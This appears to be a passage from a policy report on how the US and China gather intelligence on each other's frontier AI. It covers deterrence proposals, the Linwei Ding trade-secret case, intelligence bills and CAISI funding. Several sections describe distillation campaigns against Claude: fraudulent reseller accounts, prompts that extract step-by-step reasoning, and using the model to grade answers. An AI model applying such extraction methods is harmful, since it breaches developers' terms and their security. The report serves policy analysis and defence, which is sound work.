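But deterrence may not require certain detection. Soviet leaders could not have known that Pasechnik would walk into an embassy, and a government planning a secret AI project could not be sure that its own staff would keep the secret. If it thought there was a one-in-three chance of discovery and a ruinous response, it might decide not to start. This seems to be the best defence of MAIM, though such deterrence works only on leaders who would accept falling behind a rival.

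False alarms are harder to deal with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese AI "moonshot", players had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true before they could decide anything else. Real officials would face the same problem, and some of the claims would come from people with an interest in being believed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme. The deception may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped developing such weapons, which gave the Soviets a reason to continue their own programme. A laboratory that hinted at a superintelligence it did not have could similarly provoke an attack.

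A country could instead try to depend less on knowing what its rival is doing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that a conflict would do less damage and a race would seem less urgent. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable; Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify them. Resilience looks more attractive when governments can see less of one another's projects. But it would not help if a rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it.

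### What CNAS wants to track

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took up the same problem from the American side in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. The paper assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is close or already here, and examines what the United States and China would do. It recommends, among other things, a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds that frontier systems pass.

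Tracking inputs could help find a hidden data centre. Tracking performance works for released models, but for hidden ones it requires a source inside the project. Neither method would reliably detect a research advance, but the CNAS paper's lead author, Jacob Stokes, particularly worries about a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China. CNAS acknowledges part of this difficulty. It divides the future into four phases, according to which countries are near AGI or have it, and warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

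The report caused a row for recommending that the US government run a practice scenario on when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and for discussing cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes suggesting that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calling bombing the most dangerous option. The report recommends a rehearsal in which bombing would be one of the choices, though TechRadar's headline makes it sound like a plan.

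William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to attack data centres over what China might later do with them, and warned of war between two nuclear powers. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* shared his worry about war and compared the talk of strikes to terrorism. It also quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as an admission that the report was meant to change policy. Stokes was actually explaining how an earlier generation of officials learned to think about nuclear weapons, but the newspaper's objection to strikes does not depend on that quotation.

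TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Stokes seems to recognise the problem. At an online event in early September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He has also noted that it has been decades since the United States organised its spying around technological secrets.

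Intelligence agencies may not be able to get enough evidence of a secret AI project. After the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, they had satellite pictures, intercepts and émigré reports, but it took more than a decade and a change of government in Moscow to convince the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that the outbreak came from a military facility. The evidence for bombing a data centre would have to be stronger, and it would concern a machine that might not exist yet.

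## China's collection on American AI

China collects on American AI to learn how advanced it is and to acquire the technology. Much more is public about efforts to acquire the technology, because American companies and prosecutors announce the thefts they find, while people outside China would not notice an analyst reading published research.

### Reading foreign science

China has a large state system for following foreign science. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the system has statutes dating to 1958 and supported the development of Chinese nuclear weapons. The central government directs it, but the staff work in separate, connected organisations at every level. The best known is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

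CSET puts the staff at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. They cover all of science and technology, so the number who follow AI must be much smaller. The headcount also does not show how much they translate or whether anyone important reads the translations.

The ministry also has science diplomats in 52 countries who report on local breakthroughs and look for investments for Chinese companies, according to *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021). Hannas and Chang (2019) treat the monitoring of scientific literature as one part of a programme that also sends students abroad and invites foreign experts to China, so that the country can "leap past" basic research. The security firm Recorded Future (2023) reports that the armed forces buy some of their open-source research and databases from private companies and universities.

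The American system relies more on secrets than China's does. CSET says that open-source intelligence mainly supports classified reporting in the United States, while in China it is the first resort. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence". The US government has an open-source service, but Cheng (2020) complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that people could by then read its output only on government-approved computers. William Hannas, a former CIA officer and co-author of the 2019 report, told Congress that American monitoring of foreign science was "frankly pathetic" (The Washington Times, 2023).

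Much of this account comes from researchers at CSET, which wants the United States to build a national centre for such work and so has a reason to stress the contrast between the two countries. The 100,000 figure is also not a fair measure of how far behind the Americans are, because the Chinese system, as CSET itself points out, both tracks foreign technology and transfers it to China. An American centre would not need staff for the transfers.

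### What papers cannot show

The leading American models are closed, so Chinese evaluators cannot download them and test them on their own servers. American companies also block customers in China, and China's internet controls block the American services. Evaluators therefore usually have to reach these models through resellers or false accounts.

Some American models are out of reach because they are not open to the public. In testimony to a congressional commission in April, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. That slightly overstates the case, because an informant at an organisation with access could describe the model without taking it. But he is right that for unreleased models, the aims of assessing a model and acquiring it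 start to merge.

A model's weights, the numbers that define it, would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief could run the model at once. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He relies on another group's report of this belief, which is much weaker evidence than a documented theft. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to the company's employees, but that shows only an attempt.

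Lohn doubts that China wants American AI as badly as Americans assume. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China is trying to spread cheap, adequate ones as widely as possible. Its leaders also worry about depending on foreign technology that could be cut off or contain hidden triggers. Even so, he says, China is acquiring expertise, chips and models.

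### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models.

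Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

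The ruling depended largely on timing. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, promising to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure, and they had evidence that he meant to work with two state-controlled bodies. But he had copied the files months earlier, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Judge Chhabria found too little evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind then. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) also quotes Chhabria as seeing no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

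On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and four other Chinese companies, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One was MiraclePlus, a venture firm that the department said had given the start-up seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing, The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

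Unless the appeal succeeds, the case against Ding proves commercial theft, not Chinese state collection, and older accounts need correcting to reflect this. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the encounter with Chinese intelligence officers that Mahmood told Congress in April had sparked the thefts. Reuters reports that prosecutors dated the first thefts to when a Chinese company was courting Ding. The Chinese state might still have gained from a supercomputer built on Google's designs, whoever ordered the theft.

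### Sixteen million exchanges

A company can distill a stronger model without breaking into its developer's systems. It sends the model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

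| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure and the company's public release plans |

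Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model can learn more easily from this reasoning than from the answer alone. Other prompts had Claude grade answers, so that it could score the Chinese model's attempts automatically during training.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Because it was sending so many coding tasks, MiniMax probably knew within days roughly how good the new Claude was. Anthropic's account does not indicate whether MiniMax passed this information to the Chinese government.

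Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Outsiders cannot check its attributions, which rest on private account data. The US government later made similar accusations against the same three companies, though it may have relied partly on the same evidence.

### The advisory of September 2026

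On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

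A company can use distilled answers in the last stages of training, where a little good data has a large effect. The final tuning of DeepSeek's V3 took under 0.2 per cent of its computing time. Billions of tokens can therefore matter, even though 10 billion would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that V3 was trained on.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, saying it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek's own list of what the figure excluded did not mention such data.

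CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can only have helped to train later versions.

The agencies suggest that American companies should quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models or vary the answers those users get. This would also make it harder for China to assess American AI. A Chinese evaluator using a false account could not be sure which model had answered, and might conclude that American AI was less advanced than it is.

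### Companies and the state

The agencies make a much weaker charge against the Chinese government than against the companies, saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence standards define it, they put the probability at 55 to 80 per cent, and being aware of the companies' actions is much less than ordering them. According to CyberScoop, leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

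Public debate often blurs the distinction between actors backed by the Chinese state and actors based in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which covers an April White House memo, first refers to "China-backed" actors and then says that the memo accused "mostly China-based" ones. Mahmood went further and told Congress that the campaign was state-backed.

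There is some evidence of official interest in distillation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found published research on distillation, some of it about evading detection. It reports that much of the research was by people tied to the armed forces, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This shows that state institutions study distillation, but not that they ran the campaigns against Claude.

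China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard. That accusation has some merit, since Elon Musk has admitted in court that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

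The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to its scale and to how the companies got access, using false accounts and violating the American companies' terms of use. Lohn said in April that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered this conduct.

### Does a steady lag point to distillation?

Mahmood offers an indirect argument that distillation explains China's progress. The best Chinese models stay a few months behind the best American ones, and he says distillation would naturally produce such a consistent pattern, while independent innovation would be highly unlikely to. He concedes it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

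The lag is less steady than he suggests. His source is Epoch AI, whose seven-month average covers gaps of between four and 14 months.

A steady lag would not need distillation anyway. Suppose a Chinese laboratory learns of new methods as soon as its American rivals but always trains with less compute. At Epoch's estimate that methods become six times more efficient each year, the lag is

lag in months = 12 × log *r* ÷ log 6,

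where *r* is how many times more compute the American laboratory uses. If *r* is 2.8, the Chinese laboratory stays seven months behind for as long as the ratio holds. It will hold if both add computing power at the same rate, for example because chips are improving for everyone. This is a very simple model, but there is no distillation in it and the lag is perfectly constant.

Published research has a similar effect. A follower can read the leader's papers. If the leader publishes little, the follower can still infer from its product that a method exists and is worth looking for. OpenAI expected even its American rivals to need four to six months to match its first reasoning model, so a lag of several months may be normal for any capable follower.

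The short lag is better evidence for Mahmood's view, because the Institute for Progress's estimate of the compute gap would imply a lag of about 19 months. But distillation is only one possible reason the actual lag is shorter. Chinese laboratories may also be catching up by following methods that American laboratories have already shown to work.

If distillation were the main cause, the heaviest distillers might be expected to have the best models. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in May CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro the best Chinese model. This comparison is only suggestive, since Anthropic counted only the traffic it caught on its own models, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's.

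Distillation has probably shortened the lag, and the three agencies say outright that it has, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. But the lag's steadiness adds almost no evidence of this beyond the direct evidence from account records. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind once American companies cut off access. If they do so only on the abilities their makers had been copying, distillation had done much to shorten the lag.

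### Breaches of American agencies

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX to enter US government systems. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit AI to Breach US Government Agencies* (Pavithran, 2026) summarises the reports. The suspected targets included an FBI crime database and systems at the Department of Agriculture. Earlier reports described a breach of an unclassified CIA system for analysing open-source intelligence.

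The CIA system is the most relevant because it might show an intruder which foreign subjects American analysts were following. But nothing public shows that the hackers were looking for information about AI, and investigators have not established whether they took anything especially sensitive.

The attribution to China is also uncertain. Anyone can download ARTEX, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI issued an alert about the tool on 13 November without connecting it to these breaches or blaming China for them. Microsoft has seen a China-aligned group use the tool elsewhere, but that does not show the group was responsible for these breaches. China denies involvement. President Trump played the matter down, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

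### Other governments

Other governments also follow foreign AI. Britain has tested Chinese models, and the Royal Australian Air Force has teaching material on how the Chinese military uses distilled models. Mahmood writes that OpenAI has reported distillation attempts from Russia, but he does not say whether the Russian state was involved.

These signs of interest reveal little about what each country's intelligence services collect or tell their leaders, and the same is true of China. CSET's researchers can describe China's system for reading foreign science because the system's staff write about their methods in more than a dozen professional journals. It is much harder for outsiders to learn what reports Chinese leaders have received from it about American AI, and how accurate those reports were.

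## Setting priorities: the threat assessments and the 2027 intelligence bills

American agencies keep secret how high they rank foreign AI among their priorities. Outsiders have to judge this from officials' speeches, the agencies' public threat assessments and the bills in which Congress tells the agencies what to work on. Officials and advisers have called for more attention to foreign technology since at least 2021, but the public parts of the 2027 intelligence bills deal mostly with protecting and using American AI.

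### What a higher rank costs

A higher rank gives a subject earlier access to the analysts and satellites the agencies already have. It does not add more, so other subjects wait longer.

If the Director of National Intelligence moves Chinese frontier AI up a priority tier, the agencies will want people who read Chinese and understand machine learning. Most of these people already have other assignments, perhaps following Chinese missiles or chip smuggling. Their replacements need training and security clearances, so at first the agencies will expand their work on AI largely by doing less of that other work.

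How much AI collection takes away from other intelligence work depends on the method. One satellite picture of Inner Mongolia may serve both an analyst who counts missile silos and one who counts cooling towers. But an intelligence officer who spends two years getting to know an engineer at an AI laboratory has that much less time for the Chinese navy. Reading published papers takes little besides the reader's time, which is a good reason to start there.

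More money eases the problem but doesn't remove it. The National Intelligence Program pays for most non-military intelligence work. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for it in fiscal 2026, up from $73.3 billion the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The request for 2027 was $81.9 billion, about 5 per cent more, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). No public figure shows how much of this money goes to intelligence on foreign AI.

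The same Senate report describes many other demands on that money, including a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, continued intelligence for Ukraine, closer sharing with Israel, a study of foreign scam centres and an effort to understand Russian and Chinese hypersonic missiles. The United States also went to war with Iran in February 2026, and wars tend to pull analysts away from slower-moving subjects. The committee would remove some work by barring certain offices from analysing terrorism that has no foreign link, but it would mostly add to the agencies' work.

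### Foreign AI on the agenda since 2021

The call for more scientific and technical intelligence that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made in 2021 covered foreign technology in general.

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was more specific about the ranking. It gave officials 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. An agency could do that entirely by looking for foreign spies in the United States, and learn little about how good Chinese models were.

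The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office. He had already revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum, and on 23 January he ordered a review of everything done under that order. This left the memorandum's standing in doubt. Any recommendations on priorities would have been classified anyway.

That same month the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that grew out of the 2021 commission, argued in a memo for closer attention to foreign AI. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had neglected technological targets. His admission is better evidence of neglect than a think tank's complaint, but he had been in the job for only about five months, so he was mostly criticising his predecessors. His remark also does not show what the agency did next.

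The agencies publish their own view each year in the Annual Threat Assessment, a public summary for Congress. In the 2025 edition, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement is about China's intentions and doesn't depend on how far behind its laboratories are. The March 2026 edition also covered foreign AI. The agencies include subjects they consider worth telling Congress about, but a subject can appear every year even if very few people work on it.

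Also in March 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation. Among other things, it asked Congress to ensure that national-security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models. This request is about skills and applies equally to American and foreign models.

### Where the 2027 bills stand

Each year Congress writes an intelligence authorization act, which sets spending limits for the agencies and gives them instructions. The Senate committee approved its version for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, on 20 May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. The House committee approved its own, H.R. 9624, by voice vote on 20 July, according to BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

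Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Congress usually folds the intelligence act into the much larger annual defence authorization act, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*, but the defence act had stalled. The House had narrowly passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

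After the November elections, negotiators had little time left. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence act's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the current Congress does not finish the bills before the new one meets in January, they lapse and the committees have to start again.

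A provision may be dropped even if the intelligence bill containing it becomes law. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House included major open-source intelligence reforms in its bill last year, but they did not make it into the final law.

### Sharing threat information with AI developers

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA run a three-year pilot programme to share secret information with American AI developers. The agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would be in charge and have 180 days from the act's passage to set it up.

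The information would concern foreign attempts to misuse, break into, copy or sabotage American AI. The definition covers techniques for extracting a model's abilities to build a foreign one, which plainly includes distillation. So if the NSA learned that a Chinese company was about to open thousands of false accounts with a particular reseller, it could tell the developer. The agency could remove details that might expose a source, or share them only with employees who have security clearances.

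The developer could use what it learned only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity. It could not, for instance, use a secret report on a Chinese laboratory's plans to decide what to build next. The NSA could not choose participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another, or use the programme to set standards for AI.

Participation is open only to developers that provide AI or the infrastructure behind it to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. A laboratory with no such customers would be left out, even if Chinese companies were copying its models. The committee's report partly makes up for this by directing the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to draw up a wider strategy for briefing AI companies and academic and non-profit researchers. The report suggests faster clearances for leading developers, or one-time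 access to specific classified information.

All of this is mainly about protection, but it could also help with assessment, because companies would also pass information to the government. Anthropic's account records showed which abilities Chinese companies were trying to copy from Claude, and a laboratory probably puts most effort into copying what it cannot yet do well itself. An analyst who saw such records from several American developers could form a rough picture of Chinese weaknesses. Neither the bill nor the report calls for this analysis.

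### Assessments before AI exports

Section 709 is closer to an order to assess foreign AI. The Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence to export AI technology. The same would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The technology covered includes American model weights, advanced chips and the machines that make chips.

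The National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts that produces formal estimates, would write the assessments. Among other things, it would have to examine:

- how well the receiving country controls its own exports of AI technology
- the country's commercial and official ties to China and Russia
- any actual or suspected transfers to those countries
- what would happen to the American lead in frontier AI if the technology were passed on
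- whether the agencies could notice a leak in something close to real time

The fourth item requires judging how advanced Chinese AI is and how much the extra chips would help. An assessment of a plan to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, for example, would need an estimate of China's existing computing power, which public analysts know only very roughly. The Senate Intelligence Committee says it knows of no formal mechanism that now guarantees such an assessment before a major export.

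Section 709 has no exemption for small sales or close allies. If a licence were needed, one chipmaking machine for a factory in Japan would require an assessment, just as a million chips for China would. Some of the analysts best able to judge Chinese laboratories would have to write these assessments, so every routine licence would leave them less time to study those laboratories. A threshold based on the amount of computing power would probably get most of the benefit for much less effort.

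The bill would also change the economic espionage law, under which Linwei Ding's convictions failed for lack of proof that he meant to help the Chinese government. Section 810 would make the law treat any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign state. Prosecutors in a similar case would then need to show only that the thief meant to benefit a Chinese company, which is much easier. The change could not apply to Ding, and more convictions under it would not be evidence that the Chinese state had ordered more thefts.

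### The House bill

Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said its bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". According to the committee's summary, the bill would significantly increase funding for the agencies to use frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. Federal News Network notes that the unclassified text gives no amounts.

The bill would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, who would advise the Director of National Intelligence and lead plans for adopting AI. The Biden administration had such an officer, but it is unclear whether anyone does the job now. Other provisions would write the NSA's AI security centre into law, give it a larger role, and strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats.

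None of the AI measures in the summary directs the agencies to assess how good foreign AI is. The provisions on open-source intelligence may help more with that, although they are not specifically about AI. They would require the director to tell Congress how much each agency spends on this work and how many full-time staff do it. The bill is also meant to improve how agencies share open-source material, and it would have them evaluate whether AI tools could help decide what to collect.

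Figures on open-source staff could matter because following a company like DeepSeek takes people who read Chinese public sources. Congress would see from the figures whether the agencies have many such readers, but not whether any of them follow AI. Breaking the figures down by major subject would make them more useful.

The table sorts the main provisions of both bills by purpose.

| Bill | Provision | Main purpose |
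|---|---|---|
| Senate | Share threat information with AI developers (section 701) | Protecting American AI |
| Senate | Open an NSA test-bed to outside AI security researchers (704) | Protecting American AI |
| Senate | Assess risks before AI exports (709) | Protecting American AI, with some assessment of foreign AI |
| Senate | Review how the government handles security flaws in AI (710) | Protecting American AI |
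| Senate | Widen the economic espionage law (810) | Protecting American technology, including AI |
| Senate | Study how adversaries' AI could exploit the agencies' own systems (708) | Using AI safely, with some assessment of foreign AI |
| Senate | Set rules for AI agents and for AI in choosing military targets (702, 703, 706) | Using AI in intelligence work |
| House | Fund frontier models and appoint a chief AI officer | Using AI in intelligence work |
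| House | Expand the NSA's AI security centre and share more on AI threats | Protecting American AI |
| House | Report open-source budgets and staff | Could help to assess foreign AI, but covers every subject |

Sections 708 and 709 are the only entries that call for any judgement of foreign AI, and in both the judgement serves another purpose. Section 708 comes from a worry that foreign AI might find weaknesses in American intelligence systems. The researchers would test those systems with frontier models in controlled conditions, and they could do so without knowing much about what any particular Chinese laboratory had built.

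### A plan for the Moon

The Senate committee has shown what a fuller order would look like, in a different field. Its report says that the agencies must pay more attention to China's activities in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to produce:

- an assessment of how well the agencies now collect and analyse intelligence on the subject
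- a plan to improve this significantly, covering both staff and means of collection
- the money needed in each of the next five years, divided among the agencies

The plan would show how many people were to work on cislunar space, for which agency and at what cost, details that are missing when an official reads only that the subject has become a higher priority. Congress could then check a year later whether those people had been hired.

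The public text of the report contains no equivalent for foreign AI. The committee also wants the agencies to exchange information with American space companies, including about China's plans and abilities. A similar exchange with AI companies concentrates on threats to the companies themselves. The committee wants to know about gaps in intelligence collection on foreign cybercriminals, and the title of section 607 of the bill describes them as "a national intelligence priority", but no section title describes foreign AI that way.

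The committee may well have ordered a plan for foreign AI in the classified annex it wrote alongside the report. The spending schedule in that annex would have the force of law. Two of the three senators who voted against the bill, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, objected to secret activities supported in the annex, without saying publicly what they were, so it clearly contains more than routine accounting. On the other hand, the committee was willing to publish its order on cislunar space, and an order that merely asked for a plan on foreign AI would not seem to reveal much more.

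### What the 2026 laws require

The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of that year's defence act. An official statement on it in the Congressional Record (2025) directs the agencies to keep testing the AI systems they buy and to examine the data used to train them. These instructions concern the agencies' own use of AI. Much of the detail is again in a classified annex.

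Another section of the defence act comes closest to an order on foreign AI. It sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon. Senior defence officials must study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, and how adversaries are pursuing it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

The steering committee is, in effect, a customer for intelligence. It can ask the agencies how close China is to a given ability, and a deadline gives them a reason to answer. But it does not recruit sources or direct satellites, and the law does not give it a five-year budget for doing so. If the agencies know little about Chinese laboratories' unreleased models, the committee will have to rely on public estimates.

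The 2026 statement also makes orders in committee reports binding by instructing the executive branch to comply with everything in the Senate and House committees' reports for that year. If negotiators use the same wording for 2027, the agencies will have to produce the cislunar plan even though the bill does not mention it. An order on foreign AI could become binding in the same way.

Agencies do not always obey, however. The 2025 intelligence act required a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the two committees complained that nobody had set it up and that the agencies had not responded to repeated questions about it. The committees gave the officials responsible another 30 days.

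### Can a higher priority inflate the threat?

Some people worry that paying more attention to foreign AI will make it look more dangerous than it is. An official who used to get three reports a month on Chinese laboratories and now gets thirty may think that China has sped up, even if only the number of reports has changed. An office that exists to watch a threat also has a reason to avoid concluding that the threat is small. During the missile gap debate, the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers came from the military service that stood to gain most from them.

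In the best-known AI example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had shown little evidence that China was in such a race. Lohn's later doubts about China's aims support this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would see such an American project as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it.

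The criticism of the evidence was fair. DeepSeek's founder had said publicly that he was pursuing AGI, but a company's ambition does not show that its government is running a crash programme. The recommendation depended on a claim about Chinese intentions, which are the hardest thing for intelligence agencies to establish.

But if the commission overstated the race, that was also a reason to find out more about what China was doing. Satellite searches corrected the forecasts of Soviet missiles, and giving those searches a low priority would have left the forecasts uncorrected. A low priority can also leave a real advance hidden, as the agencies' low estimates of Soviet uranium did before 1949.

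The wording of an order matters a lot. The Senate committee's cislunar order begins by stating that China is "moving aggressively", so analysts know what answer the committee expects. Congress could instead use an order on AI to ask whether China has a state programme to build AGI, what evidence would count against it, and how the answer has changed since the last report. Section 603 of the Senate bill would help a little by writing the current analytic standards into law, including the duty to consider other explanations.

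This reply works better inside the government than outside it. A politician can still claim that China has a crash programme when a classified report says it has none, and the analysts who wrote the report cannot answer in public. The assessments under section 709 might reduce this problem, because their main text would have to be unclassified. Congress could then publish the agencies' judgements about China's progress, and outside researchers could compare them with tests of Chinese models. The bill does not require publication, though the committee demands it for the report on scam centres.

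## Who does the analysis: staff, pay and institutions

Making foreign AI a higher intelligence priority achieves little if nobody is available to study it. The intelligence agencies keep secret how many of their analysts study foreign AI, but the budget and approximate size of CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests Chinese models, are public.

### What CAISI has to work with

The best-known count of CAISI's staff, 20 to 30 full-time employees, comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), which the America First Policy Institute published in March. Mahmood put the office's total funding since its founding at $30 million and proposed $50 million to $100 million a year. He testified in April that two documents alone had given the office at least 21 tasks, or roughly one for each employee.

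Six of those tasks come from a June 2025 announcement by the commerce secretary and 15 from the AI Action Plan. Only about four directly concern foreign AI: testing Chinese models for Communist Party bias, checking AI systems for foreign influence, assessing international competition, and helping other agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The rest include organising a hackathon and revising the government's cybersecurity playbooks. Intelligence agencies also ask CAISI for help, and Mahmood says its size limits how much it can give.

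The $30 million covers three years. CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

| Budget | Amount a year |
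|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI's 2026 funding with the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| America First Policy Institute's proposal | $50–100 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |
| UK AI Security Institute (calculated from press comparisons) | $80–90 million |

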